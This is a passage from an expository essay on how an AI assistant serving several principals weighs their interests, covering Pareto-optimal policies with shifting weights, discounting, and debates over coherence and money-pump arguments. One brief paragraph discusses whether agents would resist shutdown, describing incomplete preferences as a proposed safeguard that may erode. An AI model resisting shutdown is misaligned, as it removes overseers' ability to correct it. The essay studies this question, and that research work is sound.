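This is consistent with the convexity argument, by which every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, because that argument concerns whole policies, judged before the robot has seen anything. Judged in advance, the bet maximises an equally weighted sum of the utility Alice expects and the utility Bob expects. The robot goes wrong only if it applies the same equal weights again after looking at the cake.

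### The general rule

Critch and Russell's theorem covers any finite series of observations and actions. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that at every step the policy picks the action a with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁ if a] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂ if a]

Conversely, any policy that does this with two positive starting weights is Pareto-optimal. Each principal's term has three factors:

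- The starting weight w is zero or more, and the two add up to 1. The principals could settle them by bargaining.
- P₁ is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed, given the actions it took. The actions themselves don't count as evidence for or against her, because the robot chose them.
- E₁ is the utility that Alice would expect from the action if she updated her own beliefs on what the robot has seen. The robot never uses Bob's beliefs, or an average, to judge what is good for Alice.

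Suppose the starting weights in the cake example are both ½. After a red cake, Alice's weight is ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. After a green cake the numbers are reversed, so Bob gets it. The robot settles the bet in the same way if Alice's starting weight is anything between 2/11 and 9/11.

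The proof turns the two principals' problem into an imaginary problem for one agent. In this problem, somebody tosses a weighted coin before the robot starts, and the robot never sees how it lands. With probability w₁ the world works as Alice believes and the robot receives Alice's utility, and with probability w₂ the world works as Bob believes and the robot receives Bob's. The robot's expected utility is then the weighted sum that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises, so the policy must be the best one for a single agent that is unsure how the coin landed. As that agent makes observations, it updates by Bayes' rule, and the probability it gives to Alice's side of the coin is proportional to w₁ × P₁(observations so far).

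The robot therefore has one utility function and is coherent, as long as the outcomes include which way the imaginary coin fell. But it has no stable weights on Alice and Bob. Critch points out that the coin links the question of how the world works to the question of whose goals ought to count, which philosophers usually keep separate. He suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel as if they were answering a moral question by observation.

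If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they multiply both terms by the same number and don't affect which action scores highest. The robot then maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's formula.

Even a moderate disagreement can shift the weights a long way. Suppose Ana thinks each client has an 80% chance of replying on time, Ben thinks 50%, and both treat the clients as independent. Each punctual reply multiplies the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each late one multiplies it by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the ratio starts at 1:1, it will be about 7:1 after ten clients if eight are punctual, and about 1:9 if only five are. The new ratio applies to everything the assistant does for Ana and Ben, including slide decks unrelated to clients. Their manager would see in her log that the weights had changed between March and August,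 and she might conclude that the assistant was inconsistent. She would need to know what Ana and Ben had each predicted to find out that it was following a policy both would have chosen in January.

Critch and Russell call it a critical assumption that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob learned that Alice had already peeked at the cake, he would change his mind about the colour and no longer take the bet. Critch suggests that in such cases one principal might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. He also notes that a Pareto-optimal policy may ignore Bob, who would then refuse to share the robot if he could do better alone.

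### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell implemented the theorem in a working program in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (NeurIPS 2018). Their agent moves north, south, east or west on a small grid with two kinds of goal. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is icy, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The researchers computed the policy in advance with a planning algorithm, then ran it both with and without ice.

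In the world without ice, the agent set off towards goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. The first principal gave each success a probability of 1 and the second gave it 0.8, so eight successes raised the first principal's relative weight about sixfold. In the world with ice, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had given a slip a probability of zero, so that principal's weight dropped to zero at once. No later observation could restore it, because zero times anything is zero.

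Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing side would notice, since a principal who expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to end the arrangement. They simulated 100 runs from each point along the way, using the losing principal's beliefs. In the world without ice, the second principal would have remained hopeful until the agent turned at frame 9. On the ice, the first principal would have lost hope after one move. The theorem assumes that the principals choose a policy once and don't change it, so it doesn't address what happens if one of them withdraws.

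In the published reviews (NIPS, 2018), the referees found the idea original but asked for more experiments. One objected to the word "learning" because the program receives both principals' models of the world in advance and calculates the best policy, rather than learning from reward. The experiment therefore can't show that training produces an agent with shifting weights. Another referee doubted that people would accept the arrangement, because they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

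The cake example shows that a principal can gain by misreporting beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob reports honestly, but Alice claims to think red and green equally likely. After a red cake the weights are 5:1 in her favour, and she still gets all of it. After a green cake they are only 9:5 in Bob's favour, too little to give him the whole cake, so the robot cuts it in half. Alice, who is really 90% sure of red, now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. The referee who objected to "learning" also liked the fact that principals gain by supplying beliefs that predict well, and wrongly thought this removed the problem of cheating. Critch had listed incentives to misreport beliefs among the problems his theorem leaves open.

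### One set of beliefs for everyone

The robot keeps Alice's and Bob's beliefs separate and uses each person's beliefs only to calculate that person's expected utility. A more ordinary chooser would have a single probability for red, perhaps an average of theirs, and fixed weights on their utilities, but it will sometimes reject what both principals want. If it weights Alice and Bob equally, the bet scores 15 whichever colour turns up, because exactly one of them gets the whole cake. Halving the cake scores 20. This chooser therefore prefers to halve the cake whatever it believes about the colour, although Alice and Bob both prefer the bet.

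Economists had proved general results of this kind long before. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They showed that if the group must also accept any belief all its members share and always make Pareto-optimal decisions, it has to take its beliefs from one member alone.

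Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for people who satisfy Savage's axioms, and so each have their own utility function and probabilities. An observer who also satisfies the axioms tries to respect their unanimous preferences. If the people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, an observer who follows every unanimous strict preference must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If the observer must also side with anyone who has a preference when everyone else is indifferent, no such observer can exist.

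These results don't apply to Critch and Russell's robot because its beliefs and values aren't separate. The imaginary coin determines both how the world works and whose utility counts, so the value of giving Alice a cake depends on which world the robot is in. Mongin explicitly excludes utilities that depend on the state of the world in this way.

Allowing the principals to be less certain of their beliefs does not help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows each person to hold a range of probabilities. It also requires that society never rank one option at least as high as another unless at least one person does too. Under this requirement and the usual Pareto condition, society can take everyone's preferences into account only if they all share one exact set of probabilities. If they share a range instead, one person's tastes and beliefs must decide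 everything.

### Unanimity for contradictory reasons

Another response is to deny that an agreement like Alice and Bob's deserves respect. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) imagines a poor country with a traditional way of life and a rich, fast-growing neighbour across the river. Everyone in the poor country wants a bridge. Some expect it to bring in foreign goods and techniques that will replace the old ways, and want it for that reason. The others value the old ways and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. An international organisation will pay for it if the people agree. Mongin thinks the organisation should give their agreement no weight, because one group wants the bridge for an effect that the other does not expect and would hate. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity.

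Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel. For each of them, winning has a utility of 1, calling off the duel 0 and losing −5. If each is 85% sure of winning, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from the duel and would rather fight. But fighting is better than calling it off only for someone whose chance of winning is above 5/6, and they can't both have such a chance, so they agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong.

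They narrow the Pareto condition so that it requires society to be indifferent between two options only when everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities. The weights on probabilities must add up to 1. The weights on people's utilities are therefore fixed again, even though the people disagree about the facts. A robot that followed this rule with equal weights would halve the cake, and the condition would not require it to let Alice and Bob bet, even if they both preferred to.

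Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a related test. Everyone must prefer the change, and there must be a single belief under which they would all gain from it. The cake bet fails because it beats half a cake for Alice only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if it is below 1/3. An exchange based on tastes can pass. If Alice prefers icing and Bob prefers sponge, both can gain from swapping whatever they believe about the colour of the cake.

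Whether the weights should change thus depends partly on who is choosing. Mongin's argument is about an outside observer, who needs her own reasons to endorse what people want, but Alice and Bob don't need an observer's approval to set up a robot that they own. Critch and Russell have in mind principals who can walk away, such as two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build separate ones. Before they know whose predictions are right, both nations would prefer a system that settles their bets, and they may refuse to share one that doesn't. The case for letting predictions determine the weights is much weaker for an assistant that has no instructions on how to treat two colleagues who disagree. If the assistant has better information than the colleagues, it would also be evaluating each action using beliefs that it has good evidence against.

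Averaging people's beliefs has problems too. Mongin imagines an urn of black and white balls in which, say, one in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely even or odd. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two and certainly even. Yet each gives "even" a probability of only 10%, and so does any average of their views.

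The narrower Pareto condition has the same weakness, as *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) shows with a horse race. Suppose, for instance, that three horses are running. Ana has learned that the first can't win and Ben has learned that the second can't, so each gives the third a 50% chance. Both are indifferent between a bet on the third horse and a bet that one of the other two will win, and they agree on each bet's chance of paying out. The condition therefore requires society to be indifferent too, although Ana's and Ben's information together shows that the third horse will win. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their information.

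If the assistant starts with an equal average of Ana's and Ben's beliefs about clients and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, the average shifts towards the beliefs of whoever predicted better. The weights on their beliefs drift as they do in Critch and Russell's theorem, though the weights on their utilities need not. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that a group can avoid this by combining beliefs geometrically. The group raises each member's probability for each possibility to a fixed power, multiplies the results together, and rescales them so that they add up to 1 across the possibilities. In the horse race this gives the third horse a probability of 1, because each of the other horses has a probability of 0 in someone's beliefs. Dietrich also found that, under some mild conditions, no other way of combining beliefs lets a group both maximise expected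 utility and update by Bayes' rule. The group's utility is still a sum of the members' utilities with fixed weights.

### Different rates of discounting

Now suppose Ana and Ben agree about the facts but Ben is less patient. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it is delayed by one period. With a factor of 0.9 per week, help next week is worth 90% as much as the same help now, and help in two weeks is worth 81%.

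Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses the example of someone torn between work and play, and the same numbers fit two colleagues. The assistant has one free hour every week. The hour is worth 0.3 to Ana, whose discount factor is 0.9, and 0.5 to Ben, whose factor is 0.5. In the first week the assistant weights them equally and compares four plans:

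| Plan | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week to Ben | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every week to Ana | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| One week to Ben, then Ana | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Two weeks to Ben, then Ana | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The third plan is the best, so Ben gets the first hour. A week later, an assistant that still weights Ana and Ben equally faces the same table. It again gives the hour to Ben and plans to help Ana from the following week on. It does this every week, so Ana never gets any help and the assistant ends up following the plan it ranked last.

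To carry out its original plan, the assistant has to multiply each person's weight by their discount factor every week. In the second week Ana's weight is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. The hour now scores 0.27 if it goes to Ana and 0.25 if it goes to Ben, so Ana gets it. The ratio of her weight to his grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, each week, reaching about 19 after five weeks and 357 after ten. Unlike the drift that comes from beliefs, this drift always increases the more patient person's relative weight, regardless of what the assistant observes.

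Pitis proves that if the principals' discount factors may differ, no assistant with Markovian rewards can satisfy Harsanyi's premises and two further conditions. Rewards are Markovian if they depend only on the current situation and action, not on how the assistant got there. The first added condition is that every principal has some influence. The second, dynamic consistency, is that the assistant's preferences today about next week match those it will have when next week comes. Keeping the weights the same from week to week fails because, seen from today, Ana's share of next week's value shrinks by a factor of 0.9 and Ben's by 0.5, while the assistant can discount next week's total by only one factor.

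The problem disappears if the rewards can depend on the past. The assistant then needs to remember only one running number for each principal, rather than its whole history. That number records how much the principal's weight has shrunk. This determines the ratio of the weights but not how fast the assistant itself should discount the future, which Pitis leaves open as an ethical question. Fixed weights work if the principals have equal discount factors or if somebody imposes a common one.

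A perfectly consistent plan also has a drawback, because it bases every later decision on how the two colleagues valued the future in the first week. In the tenth week Ben is as eager for immediate help as he was in the first, but the assistant almost ignores him. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the assistant mixes the weights it has carried forward with a fresh set at every step. A number η between 0 and 1 sets the share of the old weights.

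Pitis applies this to the person torn between work and play, whose tastes now shift over the first ten steps from wanting to play all the time to wanting to play once in every ten. With η at 1, the person plays once and then works forever. This is worth 3.200 by the preferences at the first step, but it ignores the later change in taste. With η at 0, the person plays for five steps before settling into playing every tenth, which is worth only 2.635 by the same preferences. With η at 0.9, the person plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth. This is worth 3.105, about 97% of the value with η at 1, and the person still ends up acting on the later preferences.

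## Whether avoiding exploitation requires a utility function

Harsanyi's theorem gives an assistant fixed weights only if the assistant already has a utility function. The usual reason for expecting a capable AI system to have one is that any other chooser can be exploited. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put this argument forward in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it. It runs as follows:

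- Unless a chooser acts as if it maximised expected utility, someone can lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss.
- A highly capable AI system will not let that happen.
- So a highly capable AI system will act as if it maximised expected utility.

If this is right, Harsanyi's second premise needs no separate defence, and an assistant that also respects what Ana and Ben agree on should have fixed weights.

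### The money pump for cyclic preferences

The argument works best against circular preferences. Suppose the assistant prefers Ana's report to Ben's data cleaning, the data cleaning to a slide deck, and the slide deck to the report. It also values its working time but will give up a minute of it to switch to a job it prefers. It has set aside its last free hour for the slide deck.

1. Someone offers to replace the slides with the data for one minute of the hour. The assistant prefers the data, so it accepts.
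2. It then accepts the report in place of the data for another minute.
3. It then accepts the slides in place of the report for a third minute.

The assistant is back where it started but with three minutes less, and it will accept the same offers again until the hour is gone. It followed its preferences at every step, yet it ended up worse off in one respect it cares about and better off in none. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

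The pump shows that the assistant cannot satisfy both its circular preferences and its wish to save time, but not which one it will give up. In a forum discussion of these arguments, one commenter pointed out that an agent could keep its circular preferences and stop caring about the losses. Another replied that an agent that is happy to lose time and materials won't be much of a competitor to anyone.

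### What the theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, denies the first step of the argument. He examined the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited for this step and found that none supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from the four axioms and does not involve trades or losses. Savage's theorem doesn't involve them either. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, because a chooser whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, and someone with flawless probabilities can still have circular preferences.

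Money pumps connect violations of the axioms to losses, and every pump needs extra premises about how the agent chooses. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson collected and improved these arguments in a 2022 book. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The case for a utility function therefore depends heavily on whether a pump can establish completeness by itself.

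Several commenters disliked Thornley's title. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions sometimes fail. Thornley answered that people may call the theorems what they like, but the claim about losses doesn't follow from them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the circular pump establishes transitivity. Thornley answered that it rules out only circular preferences. An agent might prefer the report to the data and the data to the slides but have no preference between the report and the slides, which breaks transitivity without forming a circle. A commenter proposed a pump for this case too, in which the agent starts with the slides, gives up a minute to move to the data, and then gives up another to move to the report, which it could have had without losing any time. Thornley replied that an agent that sees these offers coming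 will take the report at once. The commenter then noted that such an agent would even give up a minute to get the report immediately, just to avoid being offered more options. Thornley agreed that this looked irrational, though it isn't a dominated strategy. He also conceded that the pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know what offers are coming.

### An assistant that needs both colleagues to agree

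Transitivity causes no trouble for an assistant that prefers one plan to another only if Ana and Ben both do. If both prefer X to Y and Y to Z, both prefer X to Z. But this assistant's preferences are incomplete. Suppose it can choose among four plans, which save the colleagues these numbers of hours:

| Plan | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| A+ | 5 | 3 |
| A− | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

The assistant prefers A+ to A and A to A−. It has no preference between B and any of the other three, because Ben wants B and Ana doesn't.

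This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jars with ten dollars in each will prefer either jar once it contains an eleventh dollar. The assistant has no preference between A and B, and it still has none between A+ and B, even though A+ improves on A by saving each colleague another hour. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because treating "no preference" as a tie would give B the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ must have a higher utility than A.

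The assistant also has no rate for trading Ana's gains against Ben's losses. It never prefers a plan that makes Ben lose an hour, however much Ana would gain. It must still choose when Ana and Ben disagree, so the manager's log will contain choices between A and B. She could mistake these for preferences unless she also checked how the assistant chose after one plan improved slightly.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such gaps in 1997. The assistant starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B, then B for A−. The assistant's preferences permit both swaps, and if it makes them, Ana and Ben each lose an hour compared with A. But unlike the circular preferences, these preferences don't require it to make the swaps, so it could have kept A or stopped at B.

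Thornley proposes a policy that always avoids the loss, under which an agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it turned down earlier. After giving up A for B, the assistant refuses A−. He also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive preferences, knows what offers are coming and plans ahead. Suppose the assistant turns down A and then has to choose between two other plans, X and Y. It prefers X to Y, but the policy rules out X because X is worse than A. Since its preferences are transitive, Y must also be worse than A, so an assistant that planned ahead would have kept A.

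Thornley limited the policy to situations in which the agent has learned nothing new since it turned an option down, after a commenter raised a case like this one. Suppose the assistant passes up a plan that saves each colleague two hours for a gamble that might save each of them four. The gamble fails, and someone offers a plan that saves each of them one hour. Under the original wording, the assistant must refuse, because one hour is worse than the two it turned down.

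Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences force it into the loss. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. If so, taking A− at the second step can't be a mistake, so the mistake must be giving up A earlier. Thornley replies that even if this principle holds for rationality, it is doubtful as a prediction of how AI systems will behave. A system that can remember what it turned down has a good reason to use that memory.

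Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and wrote that he would swap incomparable goods in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, since an agent without a preference would presumably not object. A commenter answered that an indifferent agent would not object, but an agent with a preferential gap may well. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Otherwise, he said, one might as well point to a rock, which has no wants and so can't lose anything. The assistant that needs both colleagues' agreement is a reasonable answer, because it has definite aims and never leaves both colleagues worse off than they could have been.

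Another commenter argued that an agent with a preferential gap is almost an expected utility maximiser, and Thornley replied that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently. The gaps matter a great deal for the shared assistant because they cover every case in which Ana and Ben disagree, and weights make a difference only in those cases.

### Whether the policy leads to fixed weights

One commenter argued that an agent that remembers what it has turned down will, after enough decisions, act as if its preferences were complete, even if they are not. Thornley agreed that this is true once the agent has made a wide enough variety of decisions, but said that it might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

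What the assistant treats as an option determines whether it would also come to act as if it had fixed weights. If it judges each day separately, its refusals on Monday don't affect its choices on Tuesday. It may use three hours of Ben's time on Monday to save Ana one hour, then three hours of Ana's time on Tuesday to save Ben one, leaving each colleague two hours worse off. To prevent this, the assistant has to apply the policy to running totals.

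Suppose the assistant follows this policy, and on Monday it turns down a plan that would have saved Ana two hours but given Ben one more hour of work. On Tuesday it could save Ana one hour by giving Ben two more hours of work. The policy forbids this because both colleagues would end up worse off than under Monday's plan. Refusing a trade at a good rate can therefore rule out similar trades at worse rates. Over many small decisions, the range of exchange rates at which the assistant can still trade should narrow. But the early choices that set this range were arbitrary, so two copies of the assistant could end up with different rates.

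If the trades differ in size, the policy allows choices that no fixed weights fit. Suppose Tuesday's offer would instead save Ana three hours and take six hours of Ben's time. The policy lets the assistant accept it after refusing Monday's, because Ana gets more than Monday's plan would have given her. But refusing Monday's offer fits fixed weights on hours only if Ben's hours count at least twice as much as Ana's, and accepting Tuesday's fits only if Ana's count at least twice as much as Ben's. As with the pair (4, 4), a coin toss would have been better for both. If the assistant had tossed a coin on Monday to decide between accepting only Monday's offer and accepting both, Ana's expected gain would have been 3.5 hours instead of 3, and Ben's expected loss would have been 4 hours instead of 6. An assistant that knows all its offers in advance, can randomise and judges plans by expected hours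 will avoid choices that are worse for both than a coin toss. By the convexity argument, its plan as a whole will then maximise some weighted sum.

The weights may still differ in the next plan. A commenter under Thornley's post conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random at the start of each game and followed it to the end. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem. If so, the assistant would act as if it picked Ana's and Ben's weights at random at the start of each project. Their manager would see the weights stay the same during a project and change between projects.

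### Vetoes and contracts

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described agents of this kind before Thornley did. *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives the example of an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It acts like a committee of two members, one for each topping, who can each veto a change. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences aren't circular. But the committee members need not correspond to real people, so finding that an AI system had incomplete preferences wouldn't by itself show that it was protecting each of its principals.

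Wentworth's committee keeps what it has unless every member approves a change. An assistant that worked this way would stick with whichever colleague's plan it started with. Thornley points out that this rule can be wasteful. Suppose the assistant has plan A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. If Ana objects to B, the assistant keeps A, although both colleagues would have been better off with A+.

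Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such an agent would stay as it is. Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that the members of the committee can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. John and David share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

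John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get the corresponding offer. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy equally often, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If each gives up his veto, accepting a swap he dislikes in return for one he likes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, which is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

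If they instead start with anchovy two times in three, giving up both vetoes still helps John but leaves David no better off. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for David to toss a coin when they sign the contract to decide whether to give up his veto. The chance of anchovy then stays at two in three, and they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, so both gain.

If both members give up their vetoes, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. An equally weighted sum of their utilities gives the same ranking, with scores of 5, 4 and 3. Under this contract, the committee acts much like an assistant with fixed weights. But the ranking fits any ratio of weights between 1:2 and 2:1, and the post's general argument covers rankings of outcomes, not of lotteries. The argument therefore gives the committee a utility function but doesn't determine the rate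 at which the committee trades one member's welfare for the other's.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they planned ahead while trading, they could accept anchovy in order to get pepperoni later, as an assistant that foresees A+ will accept B, and they might not need a contract. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the mismatch can still be realistic if something else, such as a designer or a training process, sets the agent's preferences beforehand. Their argument also assumes that the members agree on which offers are likely. If they disagree, there may be no odds that suit both, and a better contract might include bets, like those implicit in Critch and Russell's changing weights.

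They wrote the post partly because Thornley had suggested using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, an idea related to the training in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. If agents tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard may not last.

### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky also relied on a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Unlike the representation theorems, it concerns dominated strategies. Suppose one schedule has a utility of 8 if a client is punctual and 2 if the client is late, and another has utilities of 4 and 6. Neither dominates the other, because each is better in one case. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero.

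The proof of Wald's theorem uses the same geometry as the argument about Pareto-optimal pairs, except that each axis stands for a possible state of the world instead of a person, and the slope of the separating line gives probabilities instead of weights. The theorem therefore shows that an agent that avoids dominated policies acts as if it had consistent beliefs.

But it takes the utilities as given. Every policy requires a single number for each state of the world, and Thornley points out that no such number exists unless the agent's preferences are already complete. The assistant that needs agreement has two numbers for each state, one for Ana and one for Ben.

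The geometry still works if each person has a separate axis for each state. With two people and two states there are four axes, so an undominated policy maximises a sum with four coefficients. These don't have to come from one fixed weight per person and one shared set of probabilities. For example, a robot might give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. This policy is undominated in this sense because, in either state, giving one person more means giving the other less. Its coefficients favour Alice in the red state and Bob in the green state. So an agent can avoid dominated policies while its weights change with what it observes, even if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs.

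Even an agent with complete preferences can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility if it has infinitely many options. A forum post, *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023), describes a game in which the player can refuse to bet or can name any whole number. The player loses if they name a secret number that someone has already written down, and wins if they name any other. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number the player names might be the secret one, but it can't maximise expected utility. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. Because there are infinitely many numbers, some number must have less than a one-in-two-million chance of being the secret one, whatever probabilities the player assigns, and naming that number is better on average than refusing.

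The post adds that the complete class theorem covers games that last one turn. This can be true only if the number of options is finite, since the player could otherwise name any number in one turn. The post leaves open what happens in longer games with a fixed maximum length. A commenter objected that someone who turns down every good bet because losing is possible is clearly doing something wrong. That criticism of the player is fair, but it also means that avoiding dominated strategies is a weak test of good decisions, since an assistant that refused to help Ana whenever this risked any harm to Ben could pass it.

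### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

Even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, a capable AI system might tolerate some risk of exploitation. Bales (2023) examines this possibility in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concludes that the argument for expected utility fails, though a weaker version survives.

He thinks the pump for completeness probably works if the aim is to predict behaviour, so he disagrees with Thornley there. But he finds no pump for continuity. The closest thing is an agent that will give up a fixed amount to avoid any risk of a bad outcome, however small. For example, an assistant that always put an executive first would give up a minute of everyone else's time to avoid a 10% chance of failing the executive, or even a one-in-a-billion chance. This behaviour is odd but involves no certain loss.

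Bales also observes that successful organisations are often exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and a vote can produce circular preferences even if no member has them. Suppose three directors rank three proposals like this:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Majority voting on a three-member board can produce cyclic preferences if two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. An AI assistant that followed the majority of three principals with these preferences would have the same cycle, and someone could in theory take money from it repeatedly by charging for each trade around the cycle. Boards still vote, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

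Coherence also offers only limited protection. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences and control the things it wants to trade. Lying or making threats is usually easier, and both work on agents that satisfy every axiom. A colleague who wants more than her share of the assistant's time can call all her requests urgent, and fixed weights would not prevent this.

Coherence also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else. Computing the best action over a detailed model of the world is intractable, so real systems can at most approximate it. And a system with circular preferences might prefer not to build a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the circle must lack one of these preferences. The successor might, for instance, pay to get A instead of C, even though the original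 system prefers C.

Bales therefore expects the risk of exploitation to move AI systems only part of the way towards expected utility. The effect should be strongest in situations that a system meets often and those where others are most likely to exploit it. For the shared assistant, this suggests steadier exchange rates for routine requests than for unusual ones.

### Behaviour over whole histories

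We also learn little from the conclusion that an AI system will maximise expected utility unless we know what its utility function is about. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that coherence alone does not make an agent pursue goals, using the old point that any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales applies the point to an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent maximises a utility function that ranks a banana highest at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump.

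A utility function therefore predicts behavior only if it is restricted in advance, and that restriction requires separate evidence. Bales suggests drawing on the behavior of current AI systems, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals, but neither kind of support follows from the threat of exploitation.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, accepts Shah's point but argues that coherence arguments still describe a pressure on AI systems. Her example is an agent that is indifferent to trading a red ball for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen. It might give up a red ball for ten blue ones and later give fifteen to get it back. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a single rate, such as twelve. It is far less likely to start valuing the exact sequence of trades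 it has made, although this would be just as coherent. Grace also compares an incoherent agent to a company whose three rotating chief executives have different views and undo some of each other's work. Removing such wasted effort should make an agent pursue its existing goals more effectively.

If the assistant has been trading Ana's hours for Ben's at rates between 1 and 1.5, Grace's argument suggests that it would settle on a rate in that range. This is a much better reason to expect stable weights than the theorems about exploitation, because it starts from what the assistant already values. But it applies only if the assistant already trades one colleague's hours for the other's, so it gives no rate for an assistant that needs both to agree.

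The pressure may also be too weak to matter. AI Impacts lists conditions under which it would change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are spread across many decisions. The likely losses must be worth fixing. The agent must treat them as a reason to become coherent, rather than conclude that the losses are good because each trade was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences. Its developers could make the change instead, but they would mainly want the agent's preferences to match their own. They could easily miss an assistant that wasted a few of Ana's and Ben's hours each month.

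## How training differs from the choices the theorems assume

Developers mostly change their models by training them. The arguments about exploitation assume a different process, in which a chooser already has preferences, keeps them from one trade to the next, and draws on the same stock for every trade. For instance, the three minutes that the assistant lost to the money pump all came out of one hour.

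Reinforcement learning doesn't start from preferences, and the model making the choices changes slightly each time the developers' algorithm updates its parameters. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, normally starts afresh, so time the model wastes in one episode doesn't reduce the time it has in the next. The algorithm also responds only to scores. If graders score each episode by itself, a mistake that they could see only by comparing two episodes doesn't lower the model's score.

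### Two contexts, graded separately

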